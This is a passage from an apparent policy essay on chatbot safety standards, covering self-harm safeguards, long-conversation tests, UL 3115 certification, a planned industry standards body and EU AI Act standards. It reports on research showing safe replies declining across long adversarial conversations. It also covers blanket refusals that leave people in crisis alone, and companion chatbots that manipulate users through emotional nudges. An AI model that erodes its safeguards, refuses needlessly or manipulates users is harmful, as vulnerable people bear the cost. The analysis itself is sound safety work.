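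Electrical engineers call this problem common cause failure. Two layers of the same plastic do not protect anyone if heat melts both. The single fault test in IEC 62368-1 would not reveal the problem here, because a tester who switched off one filter at a time would find that the other caught 95% of dangerous replies. The tester would have to run both filters together on hard conversations and count the dangerous replies that get past both.

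Safeguards that use different information should be less likely to fail together. One filter could check only the latest reply while another checks the whole conversation. A time limit doesn't depend on interpreting language, so a filter's misreadings would not affect it, but it would also cut off people who are getting useful help. Training and filters are more likely to fail together if both rely on the same examples of what a suicidal person sounds like. Crisis referrals often depend on the same detection, so they may fail along with the other safeguards if the chatbot does not recognise the danger.

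### Tests of long conversations

A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the chatbot's reliability stays constant. If 99.9% of its replies are safe and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among 300 is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If 99% are safe, the chance is about 95%. These chances would be higher if reliability declined during the conversation.

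In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured the decline in three open-weight models. They gave each model two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the model played a user who kept pursuing each request, and a separate safety model labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

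The short test had 11 messages after the opening request, six of them from the assistant. Both sides wrote two versions of every message, so each run branched into 2,048 possible conversations. There were ten runs for each model and request. The long test followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request up to 101 messages, 51 of them from the assistant. The table shows the percentage of replies labelled safe.

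| Model | Request | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline happened within the first six replies. A laboratory could therefore detect much of the problem without running weeks-long conversations, although it would miss the later decline.

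The simulated user's messages generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. The assistant's earlier concessions may have made further ones more likely, but Salmani and Lewis do not claim this, because a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim and they did not isolate the effect of length from everything else that accumulates in a conversation.

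Their results are weaker evidence about someone like Adam Raine. Neither request concerned suicide, and the simulated user was trying to obtain something harmful, whereas a distressed person may only want to be heard. The models were also fairly small, and a single automated judge labelled all the replies.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in its own tests an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, the model named in the Raine complaint. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. These percentages do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary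 use, because OpenAI picked hard cases.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by another 50%. It must have used a different test this time, because a score of 95% cannot rise by half. The company did not publish the scores before and after the change. A rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% would both be improvements of 50%, but the first would leave 40% of responses unsafe and the second 10%. In tests where the danger became clear only across several separate conversations, the improvement was 39%.

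An outside test found more failures. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August 2026. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the new version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted, and fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five harms it treats as most severe. The testers may have set a different standard from OpenAI's for when a referral is needed. They also found some improvement. The institute's director, Tom Siegel, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that replies to teenagers in crisis were generally shorter and better in substance.

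The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI objected that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited long enough. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert.

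If the institute is right that alerts depend on accumulated history, the system has the same gap as a music player that limits the weekly sound dose but not short bursts of loud music. A chatbot would need one alert for risk that builds up over weeks and another for a single message describing an immediate plan.

### Harm from too much protection

A company could avoid dangerous replies by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, and AILuminate would count every refusal as safe. But a refusal may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, and clause 6.3.2 of Guide 51 warns against reducing one risk by creating another.

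NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If ChatGPT had refused to talk, it would have closed the one place where she had disclosed those thoughts, without alerting the people who could have helped her. Simply listening did not alert them either, because the chatbot told nobody.

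The three-block model has difficulty representing the harm from a refusal, because no energy passes to anyone. A defender of the model could argue that it should exclude this harm, since an adapter is not hazardous because it fails to call an ambulance, and a general chatbot is not a health service. That argument is reasonable for a stranger's first message, but weaker for someone who has confided in the chatbot for weeks, because the product helped create the reliance that a sudden refusal would break.

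False alarms add to the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some of them to detect a useful share of dangerous conversations. It estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. A filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 475 correct alarms and 9,995 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct.

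Whether that is tolerable depends on what follows an alarm. Nearly 10,000 unnecessary mentions of a crisis line would annoy some people, but as many unnecessary police visits could traumatise them. An alert to a parent might save a teenager's life, or endanger the teenager if the parent is causing the distress. Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop talking about how they feel. An engineer could assign a class to the effects of each safeguard, as well as to the replies it guards against, and require stronger evidence before using a safeguard that might cause class 3 harm.

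OpenAI trains its models to give what it calls safe completions, which may leave out the dangerous part of an answer while still responding to the person. In a conversation about suicide, a chatbot could withhold information that would help the user carry out a plan, keep talking and encourage them to contact someone they trust. Platformer points out that people can easily ignore messages about crisis lines. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the publication that the company was exploring ways to make it easier to reach an emergency contact or a mental health expert directly.

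OpenAI has checked its safety summaries for overreaction. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and replies written without them. However, the people most at risk from overreaction are those who are distressed but not in immediate danger, who may get a cautious script when they wanted to talk. A test for this group would need to include conversations where the right response is to keep listening, and count an unnecessary refusal as a failure.

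## UL 3115 certification and the AI companies' planned standards body

OpenAI produced most of the published figures on how well ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide. Makers of electrical products, by contrast, often pay an independent laboratory to check their work. In late 2025, UL Solutions, one of the best-known of these laboratories, began offering safety certificates for products that contain AI. Chen wrote the briefing on the three-block model for UL, so the company already had long experience with the hazard-based method when it started working on AI.

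### What an Outline of Investigation is

Underwriters Laboratories split its work between three organisations in 2022, according to *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, a Scientific American article sponsored by one of the three. UL Solutions, a business, tests and certifies products. UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), a nonprofit, develops safety standards, and UL Research Institutes studies emerging risks.

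UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation (OOI), not a ULSE standard. UL Solutions (2025) describes an OOI as a set of safety criteria that it develops itself for technologies with no established UL Standard. The company published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025. A product that meets the criteria may carry the UL Mark, the company's safety label.

A UL Standard takes longer because people outside the company have to agree on it. The rules for reaching agreement run to 74 pages and include requirements for consensus (ULSE, 2026). Committees are already working on some related products. In *Standard for Safety for Service, Communication, Information, Entertainment and Education Robots*, the Standards Council of Canada announces a joint Canadian and American standard that excludes robots their makers identify as toys.

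In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone says that an OOI has the advantage of being quick to update, and that something like UL 3115 may eventually become a UL Standard. Until then, UL Solutions both writes the criteria and sells certificates for meeting them.

UL Solutions also sells training and advice on AI safety, according to its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*. A certifier that advises its own customers has a potential conflict of interest. UL Solutions says it has processes to manage such conflicts, and it does not offer consultancy to customers of several of its medical device certification programmes.

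### How the assessment works

UL 3115 covers safety as well as robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, security and freedom from bias. UL Solutions calls the approach horizontal, meaning it applies to many kinds of product and works alongside the safety standards for each. UL 3115 applies to an individual product and its intended use, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI.

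In May 2026, Slone said that UL was delivering its AI services "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Customers submit documents showing how they built their systems. Assessors look at how the company handles data and updates the system, and how people can oversee it. A certificate means that a specific version met the requirements for a specific use at one point in time.

Other UL accounts suggest a more active examination. UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*, a case study of one of the first certified products, mentions "targeted technical examination" as well as document and process reviews. Slone says in the same interview that UL tests how a system responds under different conditions. The accounts would be compatible if the assessors examined records of tests the customer had run, but UL does not explain the difference.

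The difference would matter a great deal for a chatbot, because a company's documents could describe a sound protocol for suicidal users without revealing that the chatbot stops following it after a hundred messages. An assessor would have to hold long conversations with the chatbot, or at least choose the conversations that the company must test.

### The first two certificates

UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One went to an AI agent in Qcells' energy management system for data centres. The agent forecasts energy generation, demand and grid conditions, coordinates on-site equipment and advises operators.

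The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which connects a building's cooling, sensors, fire panels and other systems. UL gives the example of an office in a warm climate on a day that heats up earlier than forecast. The platform detects that the sunny side of the building is warming faster than usual and recommends more cooling there. An operator can approve, change or reject the recommendation, and then check whether conditions have stabilised.

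UL examined whether the platform worked reliably as it took on more decisions, whether operators could understand its recommendations and override its actions, and whether it had suitable governance and cybersecurity controls. Omniconn says the process also made its staff write down practices they had followed informally, including who was responsible for decisions about AI risk.

No chatbot or other conversational product is known to have a UL 3115 certificate. UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026), which describes a July presentation on UL 3115 in Seoul, does not name any newly certified products.

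The two certified systems differ from a chatbot in who can intervene when an output is bad. Omniconn's operators resemble the instructed or skilled persons of IEC 62368-1. They know the building and may prevent harm by rejecting a bad recommendation. A chatbot's user is often the only person who sees the reply, and is also the person it might hurt.

### UL 3115's criteria and the three-block model

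HBSE starts from a source of injury, while most of UL 3115's criteria describe qualities of a well-run product. The table matches five of these criteria to the closest part of HBSE and describes hypothetical chatbots that could meet each criterion and still cause harm.

| Criterion | Closest part of HBSE | Chatbot that could meet it and still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Reliability of a safeguard | Agrees with a user's despair every time |
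| Transparency | Instructional safeguard | Discloses that it is an AI to someone already dependent on it |
| Human oversight | Supervision by a skilled person | Lets staff intervene, but only after a weekly review |
| Privacy | None | Keeps a suicide plan confidential and alerts nobody |
| Fairness | None | Gives every group of users the same dangerous advice |

Privacy and fairness have no equivalent because a leaked conversation or a biased answer can be a serious wrong without causing harm in Guide 51's sense.

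UL 3115's list also includes safety, and UL assesses whether the safeguards suit the product's intended use and risk profile. An assessor could therefore ask a companion chatbot's maker how it prevents emotional dependence. But UL's public descriptions mention no severity classes and no rule for how many safeguards a hazard requires, so two assessors might demand very different things.

This gap is smaller for a building platform than for a chatbot. Electrical standards already limit the risk of shock and fire from a building's equipment, so UL 3115 can concentrate on the risks the AI adds. A chatbot on a website has no safety standard of its own for UL 3115 to supplement.

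UL's older way of working may suit chatbots better. In UNC Media Hub's *The scoop on UL Solutions*, Dwayne Sloan of UL describes engineers in the laboratory imagining what could go wrong with a product, including misuse and incorrect installation. They then devise tests for those hazards. For a companion chatbot, one test might have a simulated teenager say over several days that nobody at home would understand, and the laboratory would check whether the chatbot encourages secrecy.

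### Whether a certificate can survive updates

A certificate that covers only one version could be out of date within weeks, so UL uses surveillance and recertification. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), a certificate expires after three years, and the customer must accept ongoing surveillance until then. These terms are stricter than those for conventional safety controls. UL Solutions' *Functional Safety Certificate Services* (2023) sets a five-year term for product certificates and requires no surveillance of the products.

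The value of surveillance depends on how often UL checks the chatbot and what it checks. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month, UL checks it once a year, and each update has a 2% chance of weakening a safeguard so much that the chatbot no longer meets the criteria. The chance of at least one such update is about 22% in a year (1 − 0.98¹²) and about 52% over the certificate's three years. Users could spend months with a chatbot that still had a valid certificate but would fail a new assessment.

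The terms describe surveillance as confirming that the customer has adequate processes. These processes can stay in place after an update replaces the tested version, so UL does not have to examine every change if the company reviews each one carefully. But a certificate based mainly on good processes provides weaker evidence about what the chatbot tells people. UL accepts this limit for its separate ISO/IEC 42001 service in UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), which state that certification does not guarantee the safety of any specific AI system.

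UL could combine the two approaches by requiring the company to repeat a fixed set of conversations after every significant change, and by suspending the certificate if too many replies were harmful. Someone would first have to decide which changes are significant and how many harmful replies are too many. MLCommons avoids the first decision by treating a chatbot as untested after any change that affects how it produces its answers. Under that rule, a company that updates its chatbot every month would need a new assessment every month.

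### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms.

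By late September, the three companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). No launch is known as of early December 2026.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly advised the president against a standards body.

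The fullest public account of SAFA's planned work is a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four tasks:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- writing rules for how companies report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
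- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how SAFA would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. Membership was also undecided, and Stan reports that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

None of these accounts mentions harm to consumers from conversation, such as emotional dependence or bad replies to people in crisis. SAFA's planned scope also makes such harm easy to miss, because SAFA would set capability thresholds to decide which models need evaluation. A companion chatbot can run on a small model far below any such threshold and still encourage a lonely teenager to avoid their friends.

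These harms are most likely to come within SAFA's scope through incident reporting. If SAFA's definition of a safety incident included serious injury to a user, companies would have to report cases in which a conversation may have contributed to a suicide. Over time, the reports could provide some of the data on actual harm that AILuminate's designers lacked. A definition limited to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI systems would exclude those cases.

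### UL's history as an argument for industry standards

Supporters of industry-led standards can point to UL itself as a case where private companies did not wait for a government to write the rules. It began as a way for insurance companies to standardise fire and safety testing when electricity was spreading into homes, according to the notes for Decoder's *That UL safety logo is a lot more complicated than it looks* (2026), a podcast interview with UL Solutions' chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon. Slone argues that electricity, aviation and biotechnology spread widely only after credible oversight gave the public confidence in them. In UL Solutions (2026), Scanlon makes a similar case for independent testing and shared standards as products depend more on software.

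An industry body may also have resources that a government agency lacks. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. Some members of SAFA's working group doubt that the government's centre has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

UL's early history supports SAFA less than it first appears to. Insurers had to pay when a building burned down, so they had a financial reason to want strict tests of other companies' products, whereas SAFA's founders would be setting standards for their own. Manufacturers do pay UL for certification, but they do not run its laboratory, and UL can refuse them the UL Mark.

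UL's certificates also get some of their authority from government. American workplace rules require many kinds of equipment to be certified by a recognised laboratory. OSHA (2026), a certificate from the federal workplace safety agency, recognises UL as one, but only for testing and certification within a set scope. Government also supervises FINRA, through the Securities and Exchange Commission. SAFA would copy FINRA's private structure without that supervision, at least at first.

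Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Some people in the industry also worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and exclude competitors, especially developers of open models, from writing the standards. These concerns can conflict with the safety argument, because a demanding test might protect users but be too expensive for a small company.

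*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, would take the decision away from companies. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, following the example of nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. Linking hazard levels to required safeguards is closer to HBSE than anything in the public descriptions of UL 3115 or SAFA. But the proposed levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they would not apply to a chatbot that harmed its users in individual conversations.

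## Europe's draft standard on AI risk management

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, relies on standards committees to work out the technical details of its requirements. One draft standard, prEN 18228, applies the risk management methods of product safety to AI in general. It is the main attempt by a standards committee to do so, and it covers risks to people's rights as well as to their health and safety.

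### How JTC 21 writes standards for the AI Act

In June 2021, CENELEC and its sister organisation CEN, which covers most non-electrical subjects, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards for AI. In 2023, the European Commission asked the two organisations for standards on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI for assessing job applicants.

When JTC 21 finishes a standard, the European Commission checks it and may cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once cited, the standard is harmonised, which means authorities presume that a company following it has met the legal requirements it covers. The Commission listed some of its criteria for this check in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence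 or resources of the company. The voltage limits in IEC 62368-1 would easily meet these criteria.

JTC 21 missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law, cites the late standards as one reason.

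| Type of high-risk AI | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed delaying the rules until the standards were ready. The new dates are fixed, so companies may have to comply before JTC 21 finishes the standards.

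### The risk management process in prEN 18228

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that JTC 21 sent out for comment in May 2026, follows what it calls "product-safety-focused" risk management. It defines risk much as Guide 51 does. Its requirements apply to the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The provider has to:

1. Define the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse.
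2. Set criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
3. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they could cause harm.
4. Estimate each risk and compare it with the criteria.
5. Reduce the risks that are too high, and verify that the measures work.
6. Evaluate the remaining risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole.
7. Keep collecting information after the system's release, and act on it.

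A chatbot might interview job applicants by voice and score their answers. If its speech recognition works badly for people who stammer, that is a hazard, and the harm occurs when an applicant is turned down for a job because of it. The provider could retrain the speech recognition, have a recruiter review any interview the system found hard to transcribe, and warn employers about the weakness. The AI Act ranks these measures in the same order as Guide 51, with design first and information last.

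Unlike IEC 62368-1, the draft states that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. A company applying it to a chatbot would therefore have to consider users who deliberately use prompts to get past its safeguards.

The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no acceptable levels, which leaves the risk assessment to the manufacturer, one of the two options in Guide 51. Two providers could follow the same process, yet one could tolerate a gap of one percentage point between the rejection rates of equally qualified applicants with and without a stammer, while the other could tolerate a gap of five.

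This seems hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish to leave no room for arbitrary choices. JTC 21 could reply that no single number would suit both a recruitment chatbot and a system that controls a water supply. The provider must also consider the state of the art, meaning what experts generally accept as good practice. It would therefore struggle to defend a gap of five points if most competitors had reduced theirs to one point.

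JTC 21 had planned to include more detail about specific risks in the standard. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported in September that an earlier draft had received more than 1,300 comments. The committee then moved a catalogue of risks into a separate document. By December, according to ETUC, it was working through another 400 requests to reconsider its decisions and had postponed the catalogue until 2026 to finish the main standard sooner. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, includes a checklist of AI risks, still under development, in its list of the committee's projects.

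The May draft contains an annex with examples of hazards. A fuller catalogue could help engineers find other hazards, but like AILuminate's categories, it would need severity grades before they could use it to decide how many safeguards each hazard requires.

### Risk to people and risk to organisations

Two older standards differ on what risk management is for. ISO 14971, for medical devices, addresses how a product could harm people. ISO 31000, for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad.

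The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the interview chatbot. Suppose it interviews 100,000 people a year, 1,000 of whom stammer, and it unfairly rejects 200 of those who stammer. The company expects four of the 200 to sue and win €20,000 each. Improving the speech recognition would cost €500,000.

If the company considers only its own finances, it counts an expected loss of €80,000 a year and may decide to do nothing. An ISO 14971-style assessment would start with the 200 people who were unfairly rejected, whether or not they sued.

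Under ISO 31000, an organisation can make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and its risk assessment would then count all 200. But the organisation chooses its objectives, and a safety law cannot depend on every company choosing well.

Organisational risk management covers things a product assessment can miss. If the provider relies on recruiters to review doubtful interviews, someone has to hire enough recruiters and give them the authority to overrule the chatbot. The AI Act therefore requires both a risk management system for the product and a quality management system for the company.

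JTC 21 chose the product approach for prEN 18228. The draft borrows definitions from ISO 14971 and from a related guide on medical devices, mentions ISO 31000 in a non-binding annex, and excludes risks to organisations.

The Commission made a similar choice when it ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, was unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirements on quality management. Harmonising the standard would have saved companies work, since they could already obtain certificates for it. But the Commission found foundational differences between the standard and the Act in the meaning of "risk" and the aims of their management systems.

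JTC 21 still voted 21 to 0, with five abstentions, to put ISO/IEC 42001 forward as a European standard. A company can use the standard to organise its work, but doing so will not give it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Whether a risk to a right can be acceptable

People accept some risk of injury from useful products such as kitchen knives, but it is less obvious that they should accept a risk to a fundamental right. Discrimination against a job applicant violates that person's rights even if it happens less than 1% of the time.

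Article 9 of the AI Act requires risk management to cover fundamental rights and requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, so JTC 21 cannot leave rights out of the standard. If the committee does not explain what "acceptable" means, each provider will have to guess.

One defence of the word is that accepting a chance of error is different from approving of the violation. Human recruiters discriminate too, so a chatbot that did so less often might protect applicants better than the people it replaced. But even if the chatbot rarely made errors, an applicant it rejected unfairly would still have suffered discrimination and should be able to challenge the decision.

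Another defence is that the law already permits some interference with most rights. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an interference must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. For example, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act bans certain AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. In its preamble, lawmakers accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression. They justify it in the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union on the grounds that it protects the rights of others and is narrow, since it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

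This legal test depends on whether there is a good enough reason for the interference, whereas a safety engineer assesses how likely and severe the harm is. An unjustified interference is unlawful even if it is rare. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no interference at all. An annex to prEN 18228 covers how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for interfering with them, but it is only guidance.

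A provider could first establish whether the system's intended use is compatible with the right, and then use risk management to reduce accidental violations. For the interview chatbot, no probability calculation could justify deliberately marking down people who stammer, but calculations could help the provider find and reduce unintended errors.

Comparisons with medicine have a further weakness. ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to weigh a device's medical benefits against its remaining risks, and the patient who bears the risk usually receives the benefit. With the interview chatbot, the employer saves time while the applicant bears most of the risk.

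Combining different harms is also difficult. An assistant that alerts parents to a teenager's suicidal messages may lower the risk of suicide but interferes with the teenager's privacy. Since the draft requires an evaluation of the overall remaining risk, the provider would have to weigh the risk to life against the harm to privacy, with no common unit for measuring them.

### The Commission, industry, consumers and trade unions

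The Commission says it may reject a standard that does not reflect the law, but may not interfere with the technical content. It considers industry's role central because writing technical requirements takes industry expertise and companies are the main users of the finished standard. It believes companies want legal certainty from a harmonised standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts in a survey. But only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and a count of experts does not measure their influence over the text.

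CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to the public, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. The positions individual companies have taken on acceptable risk are therefore mostly unknown. Small companies have a visible role because their representative, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group that drafts prEN 18228.

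This secrecy matters more for a harmonised standard than for an ordinary one because the EU's highest court has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law. A private committee's definition of acceptable risk could therefore have legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's call on 27 November 2026 for more openness.

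ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's notice about the committee's quality management standard, ANEC welcomes stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI and says it aims for clear requirements that improve consumer protection and accountability. It has also held public webinars on consumers' vulnerabilities and on fundamental rights. The second presented a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that ETUC's newsletter describes as evidence that a rights-based approach to AI is feasible.

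ETUC has worked on both the risk management and the quality management standards and leads JTC 21's group on inclusiveness, but it is sceptical about its influence. Slides from a meeting of committee officers (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) record ETUC's view that its right to give an opinion is "nice to have" but has "limited teeth". National standards bodies hold the votes, and ETUC does not have an expert in each of the 34 member organisations.

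In the slides, ETUC also questions what committees should standardise at all. Its examples of the limits of standardisation include performance management and forced labour, and it points out that employers and unions settle some matters by negotiation. For the interview chatbot, this suggests that workers' representatives should have a say in how much monitoring or unfairness is acceptable, but a provider could follow prEN 18228 correctly without ever asking them.

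### From a failed vote to a harmonised standard

The draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first of JTC 21's standards for the Act to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Act as product safety regulation and explains that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act. The draft failed on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population, and it attracted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

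The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to discuss the disputed points. By the end of July, it had a published standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first in support of the AI Act. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in October, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives 14 October as the date it took effect. EN 18286 was then the only harmonised standard for the Act.

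The risk management draft, prEN 18228, is closer to HBSE than EN 18286, which covers how a company organises its work, but the draft has taken longer. Its comment period ended on 9 July 2026 in Finland, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (2026), and on 11 November in Germany, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The outcome of the vote is not yet public.

In its February reply, the Commission said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. It did not plan at that time to write its own replacements, known as common specifications. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October clearer deadlines for standards committees and rules on when to use common specifications. If the Commission wrote a common specification for risk management, officials rather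 than a private committee would have to decide how specific to be about acceptable risk.

### Which chatbots the standards reach

Most general assistants are not high-risk under the AI Act, so their providers do not need prEN 18228 to comply. An AI system is high-risk if its intended use is on the Act's list, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The table applies these rules to several kinds of chatbot, but the classifications are approximate because they depend on the details of each system.

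| Chatbot | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | No | No listed use |
| Text-based companion | No | No listed use |
| Voice companion that infers emotions from the sound of a voice | Yes | Emotion recognition is a listed use |
| Chatbot that scores job applicants or marks exams | Yes | Employment and education are listed uses |
| Chatbot that is itself a medical device | Yes, if it needs an outside assessment | Regulated product |
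| Chatbot that entertains a child from inside a teddy bear | Probably not | Conversation is not a safety function |

Under the 2026 amendments, a safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only assists users or adds convenience does not qualify. The teddy bear's chatbot may be the most hazardous part of the toy, but it is not a safety component because its purpose is not to keep the child safe. The toy must still comply with the EU's toy safety rules.

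The Act's treatment of the voice companion shows a similar mismatch with HBSE, which classifies a source by the harm it can do. A text-based companion could say the same things to a lonely user and cause the same dependence, but the Act counts inferring emotions as emotion recognition only when the inference is based on biometric data, such as a voice.

A company may still use prEN 18228 voluntarily for a general assistant, because the draft covers AI systems in general. The company would get a method for finding hazards such as encouragement of self-harm, but no legal presumption of conformity.

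Other parts of the Act do apply to general assistants. Providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI. The Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This could cover a companion chatbot that manipulates a user into self-harm, but probably not one that becomes a habit. The makers of large general-purpose models have separate duties. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models and instead pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice.

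The Act's ban on non-consensual intimate images is the closest it comes to a limit on outputs. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material and took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider may not release a system designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Act's preamble lists possible safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. It also requires providers to consider users who try to get round them.

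In HBSE terms, lawmakers identified a dangerous output and required safeguards against it. They did not say how many safeguards a system needs or how often they may fail. The ban covers images, video, audio and similar material, so it does little about an assistant's advice or emotional language. But it shows that lawmakers can treat training and filters as safeguards without classifying every possible output.

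### International projects closer to speech

Several international standards and projects deal more directly with language or influence. The table shows what each would regulate.

| Project | Subject | Limits on outputs, or processes for organisations? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25029 | AI that nudges people | Design requirements and indicators; no known limits on outputs |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluation and ethical use of language models | Test methods and risk management; no known limits on outputs |
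| ISO/IEC 25389 | Harmful content and conduct online | Processes for organisations |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Accuracy of language processing | Measurements of output quality, not limits on harm |

ISO/IEC 25029, which deals with AI-enhanced nudging, comes closest to covering the emotional influence of a companion chatbot. A nudge steers people towards a choice without removing the alternatives, as when a website preselects the more expensive option. AI can adapt the nudge to each person. For example, a chatbot might learn that one user stays longer if it sounds sad when they say goodbye, while another responds to flattery.

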